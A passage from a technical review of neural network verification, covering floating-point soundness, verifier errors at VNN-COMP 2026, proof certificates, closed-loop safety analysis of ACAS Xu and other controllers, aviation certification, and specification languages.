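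If a company trained the network itself, rounding error will rarely change a verifier's answer unless the margin is close to zero. The company can also ask for a stronger proof that the margin always exceeds the largest possible rounding error. It can't assume that this error is small if the network came from an untrusted supplier.

### The network in the finished product

Engineers often change a network between verification and deployment. They may convert its numbers to a format with fewer bits to save memory and time, and some chips use formats with only 16 or 8 bits. The 16-bit format BFloat16 represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, so the result of 256 + 1 + 1 depends on the order of the additions. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that a verifier designed for floating-point networks does not necessarily work for networks converted in this way.

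The difference can be larger than rounding. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark for learned indexes, which use neural networks to find records in a database. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, with one network choosing which to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the benchmark uses a single larger network instead. A proof about the single network doesn't apply to the tree.

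One remedy is to verify the program that will actually run. Software verifiers, which check ordinary code, can follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error such a tool can catch. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number above 16, where the gaps between representable numbers are twice as wide. The denominator is rounded up, which makes the result too small.

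Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance. For example, a function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. On average, the verifiers answered correctly on 11% of the examples and incorrectly on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

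These tools may improve quickly, since most of them did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. For now, a user has to choose between neural network verifiers, which handle large networks but ignore details of the code, and software verifiers, which model those details but handle very little of a network.

### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The table gives the number of incorrect results in the regular track of the 2026 competition, including cases where a verifier claimed a counterexample but did not provide one.

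| Verifier | Problems solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The other five entrants (Bright, NNV, n2v, PyRAT and Vibecheck) had none. Agate's developer attributed its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The organisers can easily detect this kind of error because they run the network on every counterexample.

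A false proof is much harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can mark a proof as wrong only if another entrant finds a valid counterexample. A low error count is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones and reports "proved" if these satisfy the specification. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs and had only two incorrect results.

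Rounding also complicates the scoring. In earlier years, a counterexample could exceed the specification's limits by a small tolerance. One verifier could therefore correctly prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the specified input region, and both answers could count as correct.

Under the revised rule, the input must lie exactly within the region. The organisers run the network in one fixed software environment and check its outputs. If the outputs exactly meet the conditions for a counterexample, the verifier gets full points and any competing proof counts as wrong. If the outputs miss by at most 0.0001, the organisers still give the verifier full points, but they do not penalise the competing proof. For example, if a counterexample needs B to score at least as high as A, and B scores 0.00005 lower, the organisers accept both answers. Ladner and colleagues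 acknowledge that this is a compromise, because their reference run also rounds its results and a borderline case may come out differently on another machine.

### Tests with known answers

Verifiers are hardest to check on the problems where they are most useful. If only one tool can prove a property and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody can tell whether the proof is correct. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this with *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark that contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples to the properties being checked. The designers know these properties are false, so any verifier that reports one as proved must be unsound.

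The counterexamples have to be hard for projected gradient descent (PGD) to find. Otherwise a verifier that runs an attack first, as many do, would find a counterexample and never reach the faulty part of its code. The one-input network described earlier is a tiny example, because PGD moves away from its counterexamples. The 2026 competition used 60 SoundnessBench problems on two networks, and only some of the problems have planted counterexamples.

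SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, can detect both incorrect proofs and incorrect refutations, because its designer knew in advance which half of the formulas have a solution. A verifier should refute the properties that come from those formulas and prove the others. But all the networks have a single hidden layer of ReLUs, so the benchmark can't reveal bugs in a verifier's code for convolutions or attention.

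A verifier can also test the bounds it computes. ACT does this by running the network on sample inputs and checking whether the network's internal values stay within the bounds. Any value outside them reveals an error, even if the final answer is right. Like the two benchmarks, this check can find bugs but can't prove there are none, and ACT still had ten incorrect results.

### A verifier written by an AI system

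Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, makes trust a more pressing question. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, adjustable slopes and a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

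Vibecheck entered every benchmark in the competition, including SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, and had no incorrect results, while several verifiers written by experienced teams had dozens. The organisers validated the counterexamples behind its 1,161 refutations, and no other entrant produced a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 proofs. But the case of SobolBox shows how much can go undetected despite a clean record, and people may find it harder to spot mistakes in code they did not write. It would be better to have a way of checking proofs that doesn't depend on who or what wrote the verifier.

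### Checking the verifier or checking its proofs

Proving that a whole verifier is correct is probably too hard. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, calls it "close to infeasible" because mature verifiers are large programs that run on several platforms. Researchers have had more success proving individual parts correct.

One such part is the set of mathematical rules for bounding each operation, such as the straight lines that DeepPoly puts around a ReLU. Designers normally prove by hand that their rules are sound. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProveSound, which does this automatically. The designer writes the rules in a small specialised language, in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. ProveSound then uses a general-purpose solver to look for a case where a neuron's true value falls outside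 the bounds.

Suppose a designer forgot a term and wrote the upper line for a ReLU as y ≤ u·x/(u − l) instead of y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, the faulty line allows a value of at most 1 at x = 2, where the ReLU outputs 2. A solver can find this case immediately. Showing that correct rules work for every network is harder. ProveSound does this with a symbolic network that stands for any part of a network to which a rule could apply. The proof covers networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters in each. It doesn't cover the code that implements the rules, so a programmer could still make the same mistake when writing a fast GPU version.

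*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VeRAPAk* (2026) deals with another component, which divides a problem into pieces. If it omitted a piece, the verifier could report a property as proved without having checked the inputs in that piece.

The alternative is to check each proof instead of the program that found it. The verifier writes out a certificate, and a much simpler program checks it. For linear constraints, the certificate can be a list of multipliers, one per equation. An example is the property from the toy network that x7 never exceeds 2.5. In the case where x3 and x4 are both at least 0, both ReLUs are active, and the equations are

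```
x1 + x2 − x3 = 0
x1 − x2 − x4 = 0
x3 − x5 = 0
x4 − x6 = 0
x5 + x6 − x7 = 0
```

Adding up the equations with every multiplier equal to 1 gives 2·x1 − x7 = 0. But x1 is at most 1, and a counterexample would need x7 to be at least 2.5, which would make 2·x1 − x7 at most −0.5, not 0. This case therefore contains no counterexample.

The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear systems, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the equations and limits have no solution. A verifier may need a long search to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The certificate contains the tree of cases and a list of multipliers for each case at the end of a branch. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each list leads to a contradiction. It doesn't need the verifier's methods for choosing splits or solving linear programs.

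Isac and colleagues first added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou, along with a checker written in C++. The checker used floating-point numbers and had not been proved correct, so it raised some of the same doubts as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that if the new checker accepts a certificate, the original constraints have no solution. It also uses exact arithmetic, so if Marabou's rounding errors have spoiled the multipliers, the checker rejects the certificate and the user gets no proof rather than a false one.

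On two benchmarks, the Imandra checker took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original verification and C++ checking combined. Certificates grow with the number of cases, because Marabou's format needs a list of multipliers for every case at the end of a branch, and the fastest verifiers may process hundreds of thousands of cases per property.

Coverage is also limited. The Imandra checker accepts only Marabou's certificates for ReLU networks, although Desmartin and colleagues expect the method to extend to other piecewise-linear activation functions. NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking proofs. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

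Even a valid certificate covers only the equations given to the checker. If the verifier misread the network file, the checker would confirm a proof about the wrong network. A certificate can expose a bug or a rounding error in the verifier, but because the equations describe exact arithmetic, the certificate can't rule out a rounding error in the deployed network.

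## Certifying a physical system that contains a network

An aircraft that follows a network's answers can crash even if the network gives a sensible answer in every situation a verifier checks. Each answer changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next inputs, so safety depends on the whole sequence. Researchers call analysis of the network alone "open-loop" and analysis of the network together with the system it controls "closed-loop".

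### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Researchers have analysed ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in both ways. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. A proposed replacement approximates the table with 45 small networks that need about 3 megabytes.

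Once a second, the controller issues one of five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The controller chooses a network based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine options).

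Katz and colleagues wrote ten input-output properties for these networks, one of which requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Ladner and colleagues explain that the verification competition tests four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved all 186 in 2026.

Suppose the controller alternated between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. Every output would satisfy that property, yet the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". They should hold, but they don't show that the aircraft stays safe over time.

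### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent every near mid-air collision, which in their model means two aircraft at the same altitude coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. They chose assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once.

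Their method only has to run the networks, not bound their outputs. It rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each network sees them, so the controller behaves like a table with finitely many entries. The search then starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. With grid steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 sets.
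2. For each set, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate, so this step is exact.
3. Run the networks on every grid cell in the earlier set, and keep only the cells where the controller would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from step 2. If no cells remain, this collision cannot happen. If the search reaches a cell where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.
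5. Replay that encounter without the rounding. If the collision disappears, make the grid finer and search again.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred without the rounding. In one, the controller orders a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. In a more worrying one, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the controller turns it back into that path.

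A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. In all of those collisions, the protected aircraft flew slower than 453 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the difference in altitude was changing, an average of only 0.07 in every 1.5 million simulations ended in a collision. Earlier evaluations compared the number of collisions with and without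 the system, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

The favourable assumptions make these counterexamples stronger evidence, because real intruders sometimes fly straight and real aircraft sometimes follow advice promptly. A controller that fails under those conditions needs fixing. However, the result applies to an early prototype of the networks, not to the table they were meant to replace.

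Bak and Tran proved safety for a narrower case, in which the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. This proof is weaker evidence than the counterexamples because it applies to the controller with rounding, not to the original. An engineer could solve this problem by installing the rounded version. The model also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to the times between checks.

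### Following a set of states forwards

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards in time from a set of possible starting states. At each step, they bound the controller's output over every state in the set, using bound propagation or a similar method, and then use the equations of motion to compute a new set that contains every possible next state. The result is an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is the set of states the system can actually enter. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", as it is for a single network.

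The over-approximation can grow quickly. Suppose the state is a single number x between 0 and 1, the controller's output is u = −0.5·ReLU(x), and the next state is x + u. Interval arithmetic correctly puts u between −0.5 and 0. Adding the two intervals puts the next state between −0.5 and 1. But the lower limit combines x = 0 with the output for x = 1, and these two values cannot occur together. The next state is actually 0.5·x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.

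The next step starts from the inflated interval and adds to the error:

| Step | Independent intervals | True reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | [−1, 1] | [0, 0.25] |
| 3 | [−1.5, 1] | [0, 0.125] |
| 10 | [−5, 1] | [0, 0.001] |

The controller brings the state steadily towards 0, but judging by the intervals alone, the state might be moving away from 0. The intervals were not enough to prove that x stays above −0.2 for even one step.

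The remedy, as inside a single network, is to keep u as a formula in x until the end. For x between 0 and 1 the ReLU is active, so u = −0.5·x, the next state is 0.5·x, and its limits are exactly 0 and 0.5. This also works when the ReLU is unstable, as it is if x starts between −1 and 1. The straight lines that bound the ReLU then put the next state between 0.75·x − 0.25 and 0.5·x, which gives limits of −1 and 0.5. These are also exact, whereas treating x and u as independent intervals gives −1.5 and 1.

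With several state variables, enclosing the set of possible states in a box causes another error. If a square with sides of length 2 is turned by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box that encloses it has sides of about 2.83. If that box is turned by another 45 degrees, the box that encloses it needs sides of length 4, although the original square, now turned by 90 degrees, would fit in a box with sides of length 2. Verifiers reduce this error by using zonotopes instead of boxes or by carrying polynomial formulas from step to step.

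Julian and Kochenderfer applied forward analysis to HorizontalCAS, a simplified system modelled on ACAS Xu. They divided the possible states into 74.1 million cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the networks could issue in each cell. They then marked all the cells the aircraft could enter next. After 227 processor-hours of network analysis, they proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart if one flies at 200 feet per second, the other flies at 185, and both turn exactly as the model specifies. Bak and Tran later covered the same two speeds for the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, but only for the version with rounding.

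### What closed-loop verifiers can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for verifying physical systems, has a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove the specification for some of the systems.

| System | State variables | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
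|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Spacecraft attitude | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, training on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
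| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The fourth tool, immrax, proved the cruise control property in 0.12 seconds, but for a controller that reacts continuously instead of ten times a second.

These problems are small. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, and the starting regions are often tiny. The car, for example, starts within a square only 0.05 units wide. The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The docking problem has only four, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and its starting region is large. Simulated dockings look stable, yet CORA's over-approximation grows too large to be useful. In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and updates 50 times a second. Only CORA verified it, and only with every side of the starting region shrunk to 40% of its original length.

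The competition includes another relative of ACAS Xu, VerticalCAS, which tells a pilot to climb or descend. The tools simplified the problem by fixing the pilot's acceleration. With the middle permitted acceleration, three tools proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates and found collisions for the other two. With the worst permitted acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach could prove safety for only one climb rate.

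Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, adapted branch and bound to closed-loop systems. Their verifier, CLIPPER, combines linear bounds on the physics with a copy of the controller for each time step in a single graph, so it can track relations between steps. If the bounds are too loose, it can split on the sign of a neuron or on a state variable at any step. For the same number of cases, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting region.

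Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, which used the same benchmarks. It proved six specifications and computed reachable sets for four problems whose specifications do not hold. CORA, the next best tool, handled eight problems in total. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on the cruise control problem (6 state variables, 50 steps) and 14.6 seconds on an aeroplane model (12 variables, 20 steps). It took 865 seconds on one version of the obstacle problem (4 variables, 30 steps), while CORA took 265. No tool in this comparison solved the quadrotor problem (12 variables, 50 steps) or the docking problem.

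These times aren't comparable with those in the table, because Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with separate steps. That simplification can change whether a specification holds. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required position on time. The same specification fails in the version with separate steps and in immrax's version, where the controller reacts continuously.

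### Guarantees without a time limit

Cruise control has to be safe however long the trip lasts, so a proof that covers five seconds isn't enough. One way to remove the time limit is to continue the forward analysis until the over-approximation stops changing. If every state that can follow the current set is already in it, the system can never leave the set. This happened for HorizontalCAS 115 seconds after the two aircraft reached the same altitude, so Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee has no time limit. Often, though, the over-approximation keeps growing.

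Another way is to find a quantity that the controller always reduces, called a Lyapunov function. This function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. For the one-number system above, with x between 0 and 1, V(x) = x works because each step halves x. The system therefore keeps approaching the target however long it runs.

A safety certificate, often called a barrier certificate, shows only that the system avoids unsafe states. It is a function B that is at most 0 on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state. It must also ensure that no step leads from a state where B is at most 0 to one where B is positive. To prove that x never falls below −0.2, we can use B(x) = −x. If x is at least 0, the next state, 0.5·x, is also at least 0, so x never becomes negative. This argument works for every positive starting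 state, including those above 1.

Both methods reduce a question about unlimited time to a question about one time step, which an ordinary network verifier can often answer. The verification competition has a benchmark of this kind for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. To keep the whole problem to ReLUs, its designers trained a second network to imitate the quadrotor's motion, so any proof applies to that network's version of the motion.

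It is hard to find a suitable function and then verify the condition over the whole region, not just around one trajectory. Researchers often train another network to serve as the function. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), report that earlier work with unlimited guarantees had not handled networks of more than about 30 neurons in similar settings.

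The VerSAILLE method reuses safety proofs already written for ordinary controllers. Such a proof usually covers a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state without choosing between them. If a network always chooses an action that the envelope allows, the proof also applies to the network.

Suppose a car is closing on the car ahead at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2·5) = 40 metres to cancel the difference in speed. If it decides once a second whether to brake, the envelope might allow it to brake at any time, but to hold its speed only if at least 40 metres will remain a second later. At 65 metres, holding speed would leave 45 metres, so it is allowed. At 55 metres, it would leave only 35, so the car must brake. The verifier checks that the network never holds speed when it must brake, without simulating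 the car.

The rule contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second program, Mosaic, replaces each curve with straight pieces and divides the problem into ordinary verification questions. Mosaic checks any counterexample against the original curved condition to see whether it is real. This is feasible because a ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around the counterexample. For the aircraft problem below, a simple way of dividing the conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion questions, but Mosaic produced about 19,000.

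Teuber and colleagues analysed a version of VerticalCAS with 270 ReLUs per network and an intruder in level flight. The system has one network for each previous advisory, and they studied the eight for advisories other than "clear of conflict". They proved two of these safe over an unbounded time horizon, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the system issues an advisory to climb and then reverses it, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. A limited search with climbing or descending intruders also found counterexamples for the two networks that were safe when the intruder flew level.

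### Controllers that see through a camera

ACAS Xu receives distances and angles as numbers. A controller that works from a camera is much harder to verify, because somebody has to define which images the camera could produce in each state. The region around one photograph can't serve as that definition, because it contains many images that would never occur and leaves out what the camera would see if the aircraft were a metre further to the left.

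*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) deals with an aircraft that must stay on the runway while taxiing. A camera on the wing takes pictures, a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from them, and a simple rule sets the steering. For the proof, a generative model replaces the camera. It generates an image of the runway from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for other variation in the scene. Joining this model to the controller produces a single network with only four inputs, which ordinary verifiers can handle.

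*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes two simplifications that made this possible. Colour images of 200 × 360 pixels became greyscale images of 8 × 16, and a smaller network replaced the original generator. The training images came from a flight simulator, so the small network in the verified system approximates a larger network, which approximates the simulator, which approximates a camera.

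The proof holds for every picture that the small generator network can generate. If low sun makes the real controller misjudge its position, and the generator never produces pictures with low sun, a verifier cannot find the fault. Researchers can test the generator by comparing the positions that the controller estimates from generated pictures with those it estimates from real or simulated ones, as *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does for the taxiing aircraft and for a car with automatic emergency braking. Because this comparison relies on samples, the safety argument combines a proof about the controller with a statistical claim about the generator, and is only as strong as the weaker of the two.

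### Proofs about a model of the world

The same objection applies to every closed-loop proof, with or without a camera, because the proof covers a model of the world. In the cruise control example, the car needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. On a wet road it might manage only 3 metres per second squared and need about 67 metres, so it could follow the verified rule exactly and still crash.

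Engineers can respond by building more uncertainty into the model. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for their version of VerticalCAS. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but it failed at 6. With a reaction delay of three seconds, near collisions became possible because the system kept reversing its advice before the pilot had acted on it. They removed these cases by forbidding a second reversal. For HorizontalCAS, they could not prove safety with position errors of 5% of the distance, and the network analysis took about a hundred times as long. More computing cannot remove every assumption, because an intruder that is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the other aircraft can chase it.

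Another response is to check the assumptions while the system runs. A monitor in the car could compare the measured braking with the value assumed in the proof and increase the following distance if the road is slippery. The monitor has to detect the problem early enough, which is easier for braking than for a camera, because the software may not detect that an image is unusual.

A backup controller goes further by overruling the network. Tools can generate a monitor from the proof of a control envelope that checks each action before the system carries it out. If the network chooses to hold speed when the envelope requires braking, the backup brakes. The network itself then doesn't need to be verified, so it can be any size. This is probably the most practical option for networks too large for closed-loop verifiers.

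A runtime monitor with a backup controller works only if a safe action is always available and the monitor knows the system's true state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a monitor that gets its distances from the same faulty camera as the network will approve the wrong action. The safety envelope also depends on a model of the physics, so the backup will fail on a wet road too unless the model accounts for it. Verifying the network in advance is still useful because it shows how often the backup might have to take over. Teuber and colleagues suggest using the unsafe regions that Mosaic finds to retrain the network or to design the backup.

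### What regulators accept

"Certificate" has two meanings in this field. A mathematical certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, proves a statement about a model and can be checked by anyone. A regulator's certificate is permission to use a product, granted after a review of the design, the tests, the development process and the intended use. A mathematical certificate can be evidence for the regulator's certificate but cannot replace it.

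In aviation, the probability of a catastrophic failure must typically be below one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't establish this for a new system, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A proof can cover every state in its model, but it can't show that the model is wrong less often than once in a billion hours.

The existing standard for aircraft software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), calls for developers to show that each program does exactly what its specification requires. Clavière and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for neural networks, because the desired behaviour usually exists only as a set of examples, and training does not guarantee that the network reproduces even those. They propose proving that the whole system is safe instead of specifying the network completely.

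*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, examines how formal verification could support the approval of machine learning, especially in assessing robustness. EASA later said that the report identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. But the report also concludes that the tools need to scale better before they can handle models with many inputs.

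Their practical example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings, so that an airline can repair the part when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. Ladner and colleagues describe three such networks from Collins Aerospace, with 400 to 800 inputs and up to 262,000 parameters. There are three kinds of properties to prove. Small errors in a few sensor readings should change the estimate only slightly, the estimate should move in the right direction when a reading rises or falls, and readings within certain ranges should always give an estimate within an expected range.

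An open-loop proof is much more informative for a maintenance estimate than for ACAS Xu, because the estimate doesn't steer the aircraft and so doesn't change the reading the network receives a second later. Maintenance estimates are therefore a sensible place to start, but certifying one would not settle how to approve a network that flies an aircraft.

EASA continued this work in a research project on approving machine learning, with ACAS Xu as one of three aviation examples. According to EASA, the results went into the second issue of its concept paper on AI and will support its rulemaking. The concept paper sets objectives for developers, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet them.

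The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026), a conference talk by a Collins Aerospace researcher, describes it as "currently being developed". For now, a company that wants to use a proof about a network as evidence has to agree with the regulator on what it will count for.

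## Writing and learning specifications

Nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what makes an image show a stop sign. The sign may appear at dusk, behind a branch or half covered in snow, and each condition changes the pixel values differently. Engineers train networks on examples because they have no definition to program, but a verifier needs one before it can prove anything. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem.

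An ideal specification would cover exactly the inputs the network will receive in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this set the data manifold and note that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. Engineers therefore define a simpler region instead, or use a program to extract one from the trained network.

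### Regions written by hand

The most common region lets every pixel change by up to ε. It is easy to specify, but making it larger doesn't bring it closer to what people mean by "the same sign". If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region of radius 0.5 around every picture contains the same uniformly grey image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. A classifier that labels a panda and a stop sign correctly therefore can't be robust around both at that radius.

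For rotation, the region should be defined by the angle rather than by independent changes to each pixel. Turning a stop sign by a few degrees can change a pixel at the edge of a letter from white to red, which is a large change in two of its three colour values. A region of independent pixel changes wide enough to include the rotated picture would also include many meaningless ones. When the angle defines the region, every pixel depends on that single number, and the verifier can split the range of angles into short intervals.

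Camera movement is even harder to specify. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones, and surfaces hidden in the original photograph come into view. The new photograph can't be computed from the original alone, so the specification needs a model of the scene. The generative model for the taxiing aircraft in the previous section played this role.

| What may change | Numbers that vary | What the region leaves out |
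|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to ε | One per pixel value | Rotation, shadows, stickers |
| Bright pixels, which may get brighter | One per bright pixel | Darkening, any change to dark pixels |
| The angle of the picture | 1 | Tilt, a new viewpoint |
| The camera's position and direction | Up to 6 | Anything missing from the scene model |
| The inputs of a generative model | 4 for the taxiing aircraft | Pictures that the model can't generate |
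| A sentence's embedding, within a box | 30 in the competition | Rephrasings that fall outside the box |

### The embedding gap

The boxes in the last row come from the competition's sentence classifiers, and each is drawn around many rephrasings of one sentence. Each sentence is a single point, so there is empty space between the sentences that people might write. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and two rephrasings had the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (0, 1), which combines the first number of one with the second number of the other, and no sentence may have that embedding. A box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, or about a billion, and most of them combine extreme values from different sentences.

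Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between meaningful inputs and the numbers that represent them the embedding gap. Their simplest example is an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which a program stores as 1 or 0. Verifiers usually let it take any value from 0 to 1, so a counterexample might have the value 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer. A specification can instead require the value to be exactly 0 or 1, but each such input doubles the number of cases, so 20 inputs produce about a million cases.

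The gap makes refutations less reliable than proofs. A proof over a whole box holds for every real sentence inside it. A counterexample, however, may be a point in the box that matches no real sentence, in which case it doesn't show how the classifier treats sentences.

Units can cause the same kind of error. Suppose a program divides a car's speed by 200 before giving it to the network, so 50 kilometres per hour becomes 0.25. If a later version divides by 250 and nobody updates the specification, the verifier will prove a property about speeds up to 62.5 kilometres per hour instead of 50. Vehicle, a specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, lets the user write the property in ordinary units and state the conversion once. Its compiler produces the verifier's input and can pass the verification result to Agda, a proof assistant, which can use it in a proof about the larger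 program. A second language, CAISAR, works with more verifiers but doesn't address the embedding gap.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

The format that verifiers read also limits what people can specify. In the first version of VNN-LIB, a specification could refer only to the inputs and outputs of one network. Roy and colleagues extended the language in four ways:

- A specification can refer to several networks, or to several copies of one network.
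- A network can have more than one group of inputs or outputs.
- Conditions can refer to neurons in hidden layers.
- Each network's inputs and outputs have a stated number type, such as 32-bit floating point.

Properties that compare two inputs need two copies of the network. For example, an airline might require that a higher vibration reading never raises the estimated remaining life of a part. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to run the network on both. Previously, engineers had to merge the two copies into one file, which no longer matched the file in the finished product, and the verifier couldn't reuse bounds from one copy for the other. The new version lets engineers declare a second network as equal to the first. They can use the same method to express global robustness, which concerns every pair of nearby inputs instead of the region around one input.

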